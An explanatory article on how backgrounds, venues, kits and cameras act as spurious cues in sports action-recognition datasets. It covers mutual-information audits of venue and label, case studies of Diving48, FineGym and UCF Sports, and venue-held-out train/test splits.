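# Spurious background cues in sports video datasets

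## What a background cue is and why sports footage is full of them

In computer vision, action recognition means identifying what a person does in a video. Sports coaches and broadcasters use it to find strokes, jumps, shots and fouls in more footage than anyone has time to watch. The usual tool is a classifier, a neural network trained on short clips that each carry one label, such as "backhand" or "goal". The network learns to predict the label from the picture, but it can do this in ways its makers did not intend. For example, if most of the backhands come from one hall, a network that recognises the hall will label most backhands correctly, even if it extracts no information about the stroke.

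For each training clip, the network outputs a probability for every label. A loss function measures the gap between those probabilities and the true label as a single number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce that number. The network can lower the loss by using any pattern of pixels that goes with the label, whether or not the pattern shows arms, rackets or balls.

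Developers usually set aside a random part of the clips before training and report the share of these held-out clips that the trained network labels correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this test exposes a network that has merely memorised its training clips, but not one that relies on a pattern common to both parts, because random division makes the two parts alike. The paper demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position, and it learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

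### Two strokes in two halls

Suppose a table-tennis club wants to tell forehands from backhands and collects 500 training clips of each. Because of how the club books its rooms, 450 of the forehands come from the north hall and 50 from the south hall, while for backhands the numbers are reversed. A rule that ignores the player could label every north-hall clip a forehand and every south-hall clip a backhand. Its accuracy would equal the share of test clips that follow this pairing. The table compares it with a rule based on the stroke itself, which is right 85% of the time in either hall.

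| Test footage | Hall rule | Stroke rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 90% | 85% |
| Each stroke split evenly between the halls | 50% | 85% |
| Mix reversed | 10% | 85% |

On a random test set the hall rule wins. A network could of course combine both kinds of evidence, but here that changes nothing. Say the swing points to a forehand and the hall to a backhand. The swing favours forehand by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, and the hall favours backhand by 9 to 1, so the better bet is backhand. As long as the reading of the stroke is less than 90% reliable, the hall settles every conflict and the swing never alters an answer. (This assumes that the stroke rule errs equally often in both halls and for both strokes.)

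Real networks are more complicated than this, but the arithmetic matches one explanation in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field: models tend to pick up an unintended feature when it is less noisy than the relevant one. The survey also describes a tendency to learn whichever feature is easier. A swing lasts a fraction of a second and blurs a small part of the frame, whereas the wall behind it is visible throughout the clip.

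The hall in this example is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the collected data but is not part of what the label means. If a model learns the rule "north hall means forehand" from this cue, it has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on similar footage but fails elsewhere. The cue is a property of the footage, and a given model may or may not rely on it.

A shortcut does damage only if the link between background and label holds in training and then changes in use. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow verbal instructions, expresses the training half of this condition as I(T;Z) > 0, where T is the task, Z is an irrelevant visual cue and I is their mutual information, which is zero exactly when knowing one does not help predict the other. With the stroke as T and the hall as Z, the club's footage has a mutual information of about 0.53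 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the stroke. The reversed footage has exactly the same value, but the hall rule scores 10% on it because the usual pairings of hall and stroke are swapped.

### Background bias and static bias

Background bias, also called scene bias, is a model's tendency to predict an action from the scene rather than from the person. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels a violinist on a baseball field "playing baseball". The paper reports that the bias was strongest for actions that nearly always happen in a visually distinctive setting, such as ice skating, and weakest for actions that can happen almost anywhere, such as playing the clarinet. By that standard, sports footage is especially prone to the bias, because so much sport takes place on surfaces built and painted for one game.

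Static bias is a model's wider tendency to predict from anything visible in a still frame, including clothing and equipment. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) treats background bias as one form of it. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives swimsuits as an example of a cue worn by the athlete. They are associated with swimming, but people can swim without them.

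In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,583 free throws by 120 NBA players, removed the background and trained networks to identify the player. One network was right 98.6% of the time when the clips were divided at random. The same kind of network scored 5.3% when each player wore a different jersey in the test clips than in the training clips. Trained only on silhouettes, it scored 89.1% on that harder split, so the movement carried enough information, but the network trained on full images had made little use of it. That network had relied on the jersey, which was still visible after the background was removed.

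The task there was to identify the shooter, not to classify the stroke or shot. When Lei and colleagues trained a network to tell three-pointers from free throws, the pixels that most influenced its predictions were on the shooting movement, even though jerseys were visible. They conclude that a model uses whichever signal most easily predicts its target. A jersey helps identify the player but provides almost no information about the type of shot. A spurious cue is therefore always specific to a set of labels, so footage that is safe to use for one task can cause problems in another.

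### Where the links come from in sport

Sports datasets take many clips from a few events. The survey *Action Spotting and Precise Event Detection in Sports* (Xu, Agrahari Baniya and colleagues, 2025) lists a tennis dataset with 3,345 clips from 28 matches, about 120 per match, and a football dataset with 11,041 labelled moments from seven matches. A figure-skating dataset has 371 programmes in 11 videos. Footage from outside broadcasting can be even less varied. Yadav, Salehi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VideoNet* that the 728 bouldering videos in Ego-Exo4D, a large dataset of skilled activities, come from two climbing gyms.

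A background becomes a spurious cue when labels are spread unevenly across matches or filming sessions. If every match contained the same proportions of every stroke, knowing the match would not help to guess the stroke, even if the dataset covered few venues. In sport, labels become uneven in several ways. Some events are rare, so a football dataset may contain red cards from only a handful of matches, and the kits, stadiums and weather of those matches then correlate with the label "red card". Footage may also be collected one class at a time. If a coach films serves on Monday morning and smashes on Thursday evening, the light through the windows separates the two strokes. Championships cause the same problem because each takes place at one venue with its own floor colour and advertising boards. A developer who takes one class from this year's championship and another from last year's unintentionally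 recreates the two-hall example.

Fixed cameras link background to label even within a single match. The same stretch of wall appears behind each position on court, so actions that players perform from one spot, such as free throws, share a backdrop. Yadav and colleagues warn that a model might distinguish an alley-oop dunk from a free throw by scene details alone, so the wrong answers in their test are actions similar to the right one, such as a put-back dunk. They also required the clips of each action to come from different videos.

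Television production creates another kind of background cue. After a goal, the director cuts to the scorer, the crowd and a replay, so the picture in the next few seconds is a consequence of the labelled event. Broadcast footage dominates the field, and even UCF Sports, which *Temporal vs. Spatial* (2025) calls a standard benchmark, comes from it. Xu and colleagues observe that models for finding events in sports video often rely heavily on camera angles and other sport-specific features, and that models trained only on broadcasts may struggle with the hand-held or single-camera recordings that amateur analysts use. They call for datasets from more venues, levels of play and camera set-ups. Geirhos and colleagues note that systematic biases survive even in very large datasets, so adding more of the same footage would not be enough.

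### When context is legitimate evidence

Not every background feature is suspect. *Navigating Shortcuts* separates links that exist in the world from links that arise only in the sampling, and for sport it helps to divide the first group further.

Some context is part of the action. Competitive diving involves entering water, so the pool is a valid cue for telling diving from gymnastics. But it doesn't help a classifier tell one dive from another. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes Diving48, a dataset of 48 kinds of dive, as free of significant scene bias.

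Other context usually helps but can fail. A tennis court is good evidence of tennis, but people also sweep courts, warm up on them and collect trophies there. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, reported that models of the time predicted "playing tennis" when a court was visible, whatever the person was doing. The effect varies with the action. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) describes a test that placed identical animated movements in an autumn park, a grey plaza and a bright stadium. Models recognised jogging and cartwheels in every scene, but their accuracy on golf and celebrating varied a good deal, and the park biased them towards predictions such as golf regardless of the movement.

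Other cues, like the north hall, are accidents of how the footage was collected. Players can hit a forehand in either hall, and a change in the booking schedule removes the link between the hall and the stroke.

The dispute is mostly about context that usually helps. Defenders of using it can argue that a good observer uses all the evidence. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, acknowledges in its definition of the problem that people do this. Removing context can also reduce accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the segmented person alone, its accuracy on ordinary clips of 50 everyday and sporting actions fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. A feature can also be useful without causing the label. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of moonlight and tides. Moonlight does not move the sea,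 but the moon affects both the tide and the brightness of the night, so someone might predict the tide fairly well from how bright the night is.

Critics reply that a model can get a good score this way while failing to recognise the action. Choi and colleagues call these correct predictions for wrong reasons. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, showed this failure directly by animating 86 mimed actions, including a basketball shot without a ball, and changing only the background. On four-way multiple-choice questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that takes video and text, scored 52.3% with a blank background, 68.6% with a fitting one such as a basketball court, and 37.2% with an unrelated one. People scored between 98% and 100% throughout. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and mime removes the props that real athletes hold,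 so the figures are a poor guide to current systems on match footage, but they do show how much the background can change a model's answers when the movement stays the same.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give some support to both camps in *MoHallBench*. They call expectations drawn from scenes and objects essential for recognition, but they also show that models which recognise real actions well often report likely actions that are absent from the clip. *Spawrious* proposes that a context feature becomes harmful when it alone is enough to trigger the prediction. By that standard, an empty court is a harmful cue if a model predicts "serve" from it.

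That is a sensible minimum, but it leaves open how much weight a model should give the court when a player is on it. This is hard to settle partly because researchers mean different things by "spurious". Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that 44% used the word for correlations that fail to generalise and 36% for correlations irrelevant to the task, with smaller shares using it for correlations that are harmful or differ from human judgement. Only 4% used the statistician's definition, a correlation without causation. Researchers who appealed to generalisation rarely said which future data they had in mind. No rule holds on all conceivable data, so their objection has no clear meaning unless they specify the data.

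Whether a sports classifier should rely on background cues depends on the footage people will use it on. A broadcaster sorting an archive into tennis, golf and swimming can let the model use courts, fairways and pools, because they will still appear with the same sports. A federation that wants to count backhands in clubs nobody has filmed yet has no reason to expect the same pairings there, so it will probably lose any accuracy that came from recognizing the hall. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier given only the person lost 26 points on ordinary clips but gained 2.7 points on mimed actions, where the usual setting is missing.

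A background cue can cause systematic errors even when the footage stays the same. If the table-tennis club never changes its booking schedule, the hall rule stays 90% accurate, but it mislabels every forehand in the south hall and every backhand in the north. A coach who used it to find out which strokes members practise in each hall would wrongly be told, every week, that they practise only backhands in the south hall and only forehands in the north.

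## Measuring how well the venue alone predicts the label

A developer can measure how closely the setting correlates with the label before training anything. The audit starts with a spreadsheet that has one row per clip and columns for the label, venue, match, date, lighting, playing surface, broadcaster, camera and kit. File names and fixture lists usually supply the venue, match, date and broadcaster. Someone has to look at the footage for the rest. One look per match is often enough for lighting, surface and kit, but the camera has to be recorded for every clip because a production switches between several. Coarse categories such as "daylight" and "floodlit" work better than fine ones, which leave too few clips in each group to compare.

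The developer then cross-tabulates each column with the label by counting the clips for every pair of values. For the table-tennis club with two halls, the venue table shows 450 forehands and 50 backhands in one hall, and 50 forehands and 450 backhands in the other. In a larger dataset, the empty cells are the most important to check. If every smash comes from an indoor court while the other strokes come from both kinds, a model can rule out a smash from daylight alone.

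Each match has one venue, so the match column always holds at least as much information about the label as the venue column. When the match predicts the label well and the venue does not, the label is probably linked to something that changes between matches at the same ground, such as the weather or the kit.

### Mutual information

Mutual information condenses such a table into one number:

I(T;Z) = Σ p(t,z) · log₂ [ p(t,z) / (p(t) · p(z)) ]

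The sum runs over all cells, where p(t,z) is the share of clips in a cell and p(t) · p(z) is the share expected if stroke and hall were unrelated. Forehands in the north hall make up 0.45 of the club's clips, against an expected 0.25, so their cell contributes 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or 0.38 bits. Backhands in the south hall contribute the same, and the two rare pairings contribute −0.12 bits each. The total is the 0.53 bits mentioned earlier.

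Knowing the hall therefore removes 53% of the uncertainty about the stroke, whereas the accuracy of the hall rule is 90%. If the halls divided the strokes 75 to 25, the rule would still be right 75% of the time, but the mutual information would be only 0.19 bits. At 60 to 40, it would be 0.03 bits. A cue can therefore have mutual information close to zero and still raise accuracy by ten points.

Mutual information is also an average over labels, so it can hide a label that is easy to predict from the venue. Suppose a dataset has 20 equally common labels, with 19 spread evenly over the same venues and one filmed entirely at a venue of its own. The venue identifies that one label with certainty, yet the mutual information is 0.29 bits out of a possible 4.32, or 7%. Repeating the calculation for each label against all the others reveals which labels the venue predicts well.

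Small samples cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If every match contributed a single clip, the match would determine every label, but the result would be meaningless. Even with more clips per match, chance differences in the mix of labels raise the estimate. A developer can check for this by shuffling the labels among the clips and recalculating the estimate a few hundred times, which shows how high it gets when there is no link. Only the amount by which the original estimate exceeds these values is evidence of a link.

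The inflation can be considerable. In *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) calculated a normalised version, which runs from 0 to 1, for actions and scenes in Kinetics, a large collection of YouTube clips of human actions. The result was 0.397 for a random sample of about 80,000 clips and 0.488 for one of about 10,000. Both samples covered the same 200 actions, so their difference in size most likely explains the gap.

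### When there are no records

Kinetics does not list venues, so Duan and colleagues obtained scene labels from a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. The links they found between scenes and actions affected accuracy. A classifier trained on the common scenes for each action scored 53.7% on clips with rare scenes, against 76.2% on ordinary test clips. Scene labels can distinguish a beach from a gymnasium, but they are crude, and the club's two halls would probably get the same one.

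A more sensitive method predicts the action directly from scene features rather than scene names. These features are the numbers that a scene-recognition network computes just before it assigns a category. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (*RESOUND*, 2018) took 2,048 such numbers per frame from a network trained on Places365. They left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each action. They averaged the classifier's outputs over 25 evenly spaced frames from each test clip. Because the classifier handles each frame separately, it cannot use movement.

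They repeated this with features from networks trained to recognise objects and attributes of people. They then defined the bias of a dataset D towards a kind of feature φ as

B(D, φ) = log [ M(D, φ) / M_rnd ]

where M(D, φ) is the best accuracy that any algorithm reaches with those features and M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing. In practice they tried one algorithm for each kind. A value of zero means that the features are no help. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but natural logarithms fit best. Base 10 would imply accuracies far above 100%. Base 2 would put object features at only about 20% on UCF101, a set of 101 sports and everyday actions on which, as the paper notes, a network given three still frames reached 85.1%.

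The table gives the published values. The last two columns follow from them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Dataset | Classes | Scene | Object | People | Highest possible value | Accuracy from scene features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.79 | 67% |
| Hollywood2 | 10 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 2.30 | 50% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 2.92 | 3.16 | 2.98 | 3.93 | 36% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.09 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 4.62 | 59% |
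| ActivityNet | 200 | 3.37 | 3.69 | 3.49 | 5.30 | 15% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 3.96 | 4.51 | 4.31 | 5.99 | 13% |
| Charades | 157 | 2.01 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 5.06 | 5% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 3.87 | 7% |

Comparing bias scores between datasets with different numbers of classes can be misleading. The highest possible score is the logarithm of the number of classes, so datasets with more classes can score higher. Li and colleagues describe the bias of Diving48 as equivalent to that of KTH, an early dataset of six actions, but a classifier using only scene features labels two-thirds of the KTH clips correctly and about one in fourteen of the Diving48 clips. For the same reason, Kinetics has a higher object bias score than UCF101, although the implied accuracies are 23% for Kinetics and 75% for UCF101.

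In *REPAIR*, Li and Vasconcelos (2019) replaced the measure with mutual information divided by the uncertainty of the label. This ratio ranges from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of labels, and is 0.53 for the two halls. Li and Vasconcelos estimate it with the same sort of linear classifier, by comparing the classifier's loss with the loss from knowing only how common each label is. They wanted a quantity that a computer could minimise by resampling the clips, but it also suits an audit better than the earlier measure.

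A low score from any such classifier may only mean that the features were poor, so it is worth trying more than one kind and keeping the highest result. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (2025) classified clips from written descriptions of their frames. With only the objects left in the text, accuracy was 45.9% on Kinetics, twice what the *RESOUND* value implies, but 63.3% on UCF101, lower than the 75% from *RESOUND*. It was 5.3% on Something-Something v2, whose labels describe what hands do with objects ("moving something up").

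Sports footage needs two further precautions. If 70% of the clips are forehands, a classifier that always answers "forehand" is right 70% of the time, so the baseline is 70%, not 50%. Features computed from whole frames include the athlete, whose posture may help a classifier that is supposed to use only the scene. Painting over the athlete gives a cleaner estimate, though the outline of the painted area can still reveal the posture.

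### Diving48

An audit can also guide the choice of labels. When Li and colleagues had a program pick the three least biased classes from ActivityNet, it chose hanging wallpaper, installing carpet and painting. These are all household jobs, so they are hard to tell apart by setting. Their scene bias was 0.14, compared with an average of 0.79 for three classes picked at random.

Diving48 has 18,404 clips of 48 kinds of dive from major competitions, nearly all showing a diving board, a pool and spectators. Each label combines four elements from the sport's official code: the take-off, the number of somersaults, the number of twists and the position in flight. Two labels may differ by just one somersault. Online workers transcribed the information board that appears before each dive and marked where the dive starts and ends. The clips are split at random into 16,067 for training and 2,337 for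 testing.

Models that did well on other datasets did badly on this one. The type of network that scored 85.1% on UCF101 from still frames scored 16.8% here, where chance is 2.1%. The best result in the original paper was 27.6%, from a network given 64 frames at a time. The same design scored 11.5% with eight frames. Scores have since risen above 90%. *Extending Video Masked Autoencoders to 128 frames* (2024) reports 94.9%, *FineX* (Ul Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.9%, and *DiA* (Singh and Chhipa, 2026) reports 92.8%. These scores are not strictly comparable with the original ones, because the original labels contained errors and, as *SCVRL* (2022) explains, later researchers use a cleaned version.

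Most of that accuracy can come from the dive itself. In the comparison by Ul Hassan and colleagues, a model given only the positions of the diver's joints scored 85.9%. *Spatio-Temporal Multi-Order Interaction for Video Recognition* (2026) cites tests in which shuffling the frames cut accuracy by up to 33.6%, and showing a single frame cut it by up to 70.2%. A model that recognised only the pool would lose little accuracy in either test.

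The backgrounds in Diving48 do still carry some information about the label, however. In *Recur, Attend or Convolve?*, Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues (2021) trained several networks on ordinary Diving48 clips and then covered the divers in the test clips with plain boxes. Accuracy should have dropped to chance, but two networks that scored 50% on the untouched clips still scored about 7% and 10%, close to the 7% that scene features achieved in *RESOUND*. In some trials with weaker networks, two of the three designs did better with only the surroundings than with only the diver on a blurred background.

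This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Choi and colleagues that Diving48 has no significant bias towards scenes, objects or people. The leak is small but three to five times chance. Part of it may come from the boxes, which follow the diver and so reveal the path of the dive and how far the body is stretched. The networks were also much weaker than current ones, so the result does not show how much a model with 93% accuracy relies on the pool.

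The most likely source of spurious cues is the competition. Li and colleagues deliberately split each competition's clips between the training and test sets so that no competition would dominate either. Broomé and colleagues object that this increases the risk, because the test set then cannot measure whether a model recognises dives at a pool absent from its training data. If one final contained many difficult dives, the colour of the pool's tiles would help a model predict them in both training and testing.

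The height of the dive may also help predict the label. The footage mixes springboard and platform events, and the label does not include the height. Ignoring the jump, a fall from ten metres takes about 1.4 seconds and one from three metres about 0.8, so a high platform leaves more time to turn. A visible platform could therefore indicate that certain dives are more likely. *RESOUND* measures only objects, scenes and people in general, so it does not answer this question, but a count of dives by height would.

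The information board is a different kind of risk because it shows which dive is being performed. The workers' cuts should exclude the board, but one careless cut would leave the label on screen. Anyone who labels footage from on-screen graphics should check the first frames of every clip for leftover graphics.

### FineGym

Gymnastics has the same advantage as diving and many more types of movement. *FineGym* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) contains 303 official competition recordings, about 708 hours in total. It has labels for 32,697 movements, most shorter than two seconds, in four women's events: vault, floor exercise, balance beam and uneven bars.

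Each movement has labels at three levels, of which the event is the broadest. Within an event, a set groups similar movements, such as dismounts from the beam, and an element is the exact movement, such as a double backward somersault in a tucked position. The team defined 530 elements from the official scoring code and found examples of 354. They trained their own annotators, who identified each element by answering a fixed series of questions about the movement. Researchers mostly test on the subsets Gym99, which has 99 fairly balanced classes, and Gym288, which has 288 classes, many of them rare.

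Still frames become less useful as the labels become finer. Three frames per clip gave 98% accuracy on events and 95% on sets. On Gym99, a network trained on one frame per clip averaged 35.5% across the classes, compared with 85.0% on UCF101. Another network, I3D, reached 97.9% on UCF101 after training on Kinetics but only about 75% on Gym99.

The best model in the original paper scored 88.4% on Gym99 and 83.1% on Gym288. Ul Hassan and colleagues now report 97.1% and 94.3% from a model that combines video with body poses, and Singh and Chhipa reach 96.2% and 91.7% from video alone. Models do worse on the rare elements in Gym288 than the ordinary score suggests. When every class counts equally, the best score was 46.5% at release, and Ul Hassan and colleagues have raised it to 76.2%.

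Gym99 pools elements from all four events, and the apparatus is in plain view, although Shao and colleagues describe the backgrounds as relatively consistent. Recognising the vault cuts the possible answers from 99 to six. The apparatus is legitimate evidence, since a vault can't be performed on the beam, but using it raises the overall score without any analysis of the movement. When the team trained and tested models on the six vault classes alone, none scored above 48%. Vaults are also unusually fast, so the apparatus explains only part of the gap between these scores and the overall ones. A developer who wants to know whether a model can tell similar movements apart should report accuracy within each event.

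The gymnast's identity may also be a cue. Gymnasts repeat much of their routine from one competition to the next, so a network that recognises a face or a leotard could guess which elements are likely. The risk is greatest for rare elements. The number of examples per element ranges from 1 to 1,648, and an element with ten clips may come from two or three gymnasts. Cross-tabulating elements with gymnasts and competitions would show how well identity predicts the element. The published accuracies do not show this, but joint positions alone are enough for 96.3% on Gym99, which suggests that recognising the leotard is largely unnecessary.

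### What a low score leaves open

Using similar pools and identical apparatus does not control for camera movement. In *Seeing without Pixels*, Xue, Grauman and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on the camera's path, meaning its changing position and direction. The network classified recordings from head-mounted cameras into eight activities and recognised basketball and bouldering more than 90% of the time. They also studied footage filmed by an onlooker, where the path reflects what the operator chose to follow.

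In diving, when a camera follows the athlete down, its movement shows how long the fall lasts. The dive causes this movement, so a broadcaster can reasonably let a model use it, but the cue is missing when a coach films with a still camera on a tripod. Software can estimate the camera's path from ordinary video, so the audit can include a classifier trained on the path alone, in addition to the one trained on scene features.

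A dataset that controls one cue can still contain another. Li and colleagues give the example of a cooking dataset filmed in a single kitchen with a fixed camera, where the objects in people's hands help predict the action even though the room does not. They add that biases accumulate, and that it is usually impossible to list every kind of feature that might predict the label. The low values for Diving48 therefore apply only to the three kinds of feature in the table and, strictly, to the particular networks that computed them.

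Two cues can predict the label together even when neither predicts it alone. Suppose the table-tennis club now uses two cameras, A and B. It films forehands with A in the north hall and B in the south hall, and backhands with B in the north hall and A in the south hall, with 250 clips of each combination. Each hall and each camera then has as many forehands as backhands, so neither column alone has any mutual information with the stroke. Together they determine the stroke exactly, so their joint mutual information with it is the full 1 bit. A neural network can learn this combination, but checking one column at a time will miss it. The developer should therefore also cross-tabulate pairs of columns; eight columns give 28 pairs. Larger combinations soon leave too few clips per cell for a reliable count.

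The spreadsheet can't reveal a cue that nobody recorded and, as with the stars and moons, neither can an ordinary test score. When Li and Vasconcelos gave each handwritten digit its own typical colour, a network trained on the coloured digits did very well on new ones coloured the same way. Its accuracy on the original grey digits fell as the link between colour and digit grew stronger, almost to the 10% expected from guessing.

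## Splitting footage so that no venue is in both training and test data

A venue-held-out split assigns each venue, with all its clips, to either training or testing. This makes the test score more informative, because the network must label strokes in venues that were not in its training data. The choice of split can change a score substantially, as it did with UCF Sports.

### The UCF Sports case

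UCF Sports contains 150 clips of ten actions, including diving, golf swings, kicking and horse riding, from channels such as ESPN and the BBC. *Action Recognition in Realistic Sports Videos* (Soomro and Zamir, 2014) gives an average clip length of 6.4 seconds and between 6 and 22 clips per action. Because there was so little footage, the dataset's creators used leave-one-out testing. They trained on 149 clips, predicted the label of the remaining one, and repeated this until every clip had been the test clip once.

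Lan, Wang and Mori (2011), in *Discriminative Figure-Centric Models for Joint Action Localization and Recognition*, objected to leave-one-out testing because many clips of the same action came from exactly the same location. When one clip is held out, all the others from that location stay in the training data with the right label, which makes it as easy as possible for a model to use the location to predict the action. Lan and colleagues instead put a third of each action's clips in a fixed test set and trained on the rest. *Tubelets* (2016), which used the same split, reports 103 training clips and 47 test clips.

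They compared two models under both schemes. The whole-frame model samples small patches from all over the video, matches each to the nearest of 4,000 typical patterns of edges and movement, and counts how often each pattern occurs. A linear classifier then predicts the action from these counts, which give patches of grandstand the same weight as patches of the athlete. The person-centred model also uses the whole-frame count, but it adds a search for the athlete. It places a box around the athlete in each frame, divides the box into 81 cells, and selects the cells that best indicate the action. The figures are accuracies averaged over the ten actions.

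| Model | Leaving one clip out | Fixed split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-frame | 81.9% | 63.1% | 18.8 points |
| Person-centred | 83.7% | 73.1% | 10.6 points |
| Gap between the models | 1.8 points | 10.0 points | |

Lan and colleagues also varied the classifier's regularisation, a penalty that favours simple rules over a close fit to the training clips. Raising a setting called C weakens this penalty. The whole-frame model scored 43.4% with C at 0.1, 46.6% at 1, 64.3% at 10, and 81.9% at both 100 and 1,000. The model did best when it fitted its training clips most closely, as one would expect if it were memorising backgrounds.

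Strong regularisation could also produce this result by stopping the model from learning much about either actions or backgrounds. Lan and colleagues ran this experiment only with one clip left out. Repeating it on the fixed split would have helped to separate the two explanations, because memorised backgrounds are less useful when fewer test clips share them.

### How much of the drop was background

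The drop of 18.8 points doesn't measure background bias either, because the fixed split leaves 103 clips for training instead of 149, and a model trained on fewer clips usually does worse. The split also doesn't keep locations apart. Lan and colleagues said only that it reduces the chance of a shared scene, and the reduction may be small. If the test third is drawn at random and a test clip has one other clip from the same location, that other clip will be in the training data about two times in three. If there are three others, at least one will be in the training data 96% of the time.

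The first problem makes the drop overstate background bias and the second makes it understate that bias, so the drop alone is weak evidence of the bias's size. The gap between the models is better evidence. Both lost the same training clips and were tested on the same footage, but the score of the model that searched for the athlete fell much less, and its advantage grew from 1.8 points to 10.

Even this comparison needs some care, because ten points on 47 clips is only about five clips. If the person-centred model got five more right and got none wrong that the other model got right, a result that lopsided would still occur by chance one time in sixteen if the models were equally accurate. The models also differ in more than their use of the background. When Lan and colleagues counted patterns only inside the true box around the athlete, accuracy was 65.6%, 2.5 points above the whole-frame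 model. The rest of the advantage came from other parts of the design, such as recording where each pattern lies relative to the body and training the model to find the person as well as name the action.

A later result supports their reading. *Action Classification with Locality-constrained Linear Coding* (Rahmani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2014) gave a classifier only the region around the athlete. The classifier scored 93.6% both with one clip left out and on the fixed split, which has a third fewer training clips. It used a different and stronger method, though, so the whole-frame model may have needed the extra clips more.

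By 2014, the best published accuracy on UCF Sports was 96.6%. Soomro and Zamir recommended the fixed split for the harder task of locating the action in the frame, but they noted that most researchers still left one clip out or divided the clips into five parts. Scores on this dataset are therefore comparable only when they use the same split.

### Groups in UCF101 and scenes in VIRAT

In *UCF101* (2012), Soomro, Zamir and Shah divided the dataset's clips of each action into 25 groups of four to seven clips that share features such as the background or the actors. CRCV, the University of Central Florida laboratory behind the dataset, tells users on its *UCF101* page to keep each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, because the clips in a group come from one long video and sharing them between the two would produce high scores. Each of the three official splits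 tests on 7 groups per action and trains on the other 18 (*Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods*, 2016).

Results on UCF101 also show roughly how much a smaller training set lowers accuracy when no group is in both training and test data. The original baseline scored 44.5% when it trained on 24 groups and tested on one. On the official splits, which have a quarter less training data, it scored 43.9%, or 0.6 points lower. Each clip matters more in UCF Sports, because UCF101 is nearly 90 times its size, but the comparison makes it less likely that lost training data explains most of the 18.8-point difference.

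In *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis*, Rahaman and Rahman (2026) tested on UCF11 and UCF50, two smaller relatives of UCF101 with the same kind of groups. Rather than keeping groups together, they randomly chose 70% of each action's clips for training. With this split, a test clip from a group of four has a 97% chance of having at least one other clip from its group in the training data. A network that saw a single frame per clip scored 95.9% on UCF11 and 95.8% on UCF50. Rahaman and Rahman credit features learned earlier from a large photograph collection. Familiar backgrounds could produce the same result, and only a test with no group in both training and test data would show how much each contributes.

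UCF101 groups its clips by source video. A tennis clip from a new video still shows a tennis court, so a network can still use the court to recognise tennis. Splitting the data by group tests only whether the network depends on a particular court.

VIRAT, a collection of security video, allows a stricter test because a single fixed camera films each of its scenes. In *Out the Window*, Castañón, Shnidman and colleagues (2019) used 19 labels, such as opening a car boot or turning left, and the five scenes with the most activity. The usual split includes all five cameras in both the training and test data, so a network can learn where the turning lanes and parking spaces are. Castañón and colleagues instead trained five networks, each on four scenes, and tested each on the fifth. Accuracy on the vehicle turns fell by more than 30 points on average.

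A fixed camera above a court creates the same opportunity, but the VIRAT result has several causes. People, vehicles and objects change along with the scene. Nearly every example of pulling involved either a red cart in one scene or a hand truck in another, so the drop for pulling partly reflects unfamiliar equipment. Some classes are also tiny. The usual split has 13 U-turns for training and 8 for testing, so each test mistake lowers the U-turn score by 12.5 points.

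### Choosing what to keep apart

The venue is one of several possible grouping units. Each leaves something for the two parts to share.

| Unit kept on one side | What is new in the test | What both parts may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | The individual stroke or event | Match, venue, players, camera |
| Match | The day's light, weather and kit | Venue, teams, broadcaster |
| Venue | Floor, walls, lighting, sightlines | Visiting players, broadcaster |
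| Season | Kits, line-ups, advertising | Venues, many of the players |
| Broadcaster | Graphics and camera habits | Venues, players |

The right unit to split by is whatever will be new when people use the classifier. That means sessions for a club that films only in its own hall, and halls for a federation that wants to analyse clubs across the country. The choice can matter even between two reasonable units. In *BASKET* (2025), a model that rates basketball players' skill lost more accuracy on unseen leagues than on unseen seasons.

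Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, apply the same principle in an audit of 128 widely used datasets of sensor readings and other sequences. A dataset for recognising hand movements in new people should keep all of a person's recordings on one side of the split, while a dataset for recognising known people needs new recordings of those people in the test data. They found 41 datasets whose test data were not independent of the training data. In 17 of these, at least one test sequence was an exact copy of a training sequence, and in the other 24 the two parts shared a source, such as a person, that should have been on one side. Only 7 datasets had a clear separation, and 65 lacked the information needed to check.

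*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined image datasets and reports that every one had images shared between its training and test parts. In sports video, the same final may appear on two channels or under two file names, and a replay repeats an event from another angle. Searching for near-identical frames across the two parts will catch some of this repetition. Grouping footage by match keeps replays in the same part as the original event, provided the match column is right.

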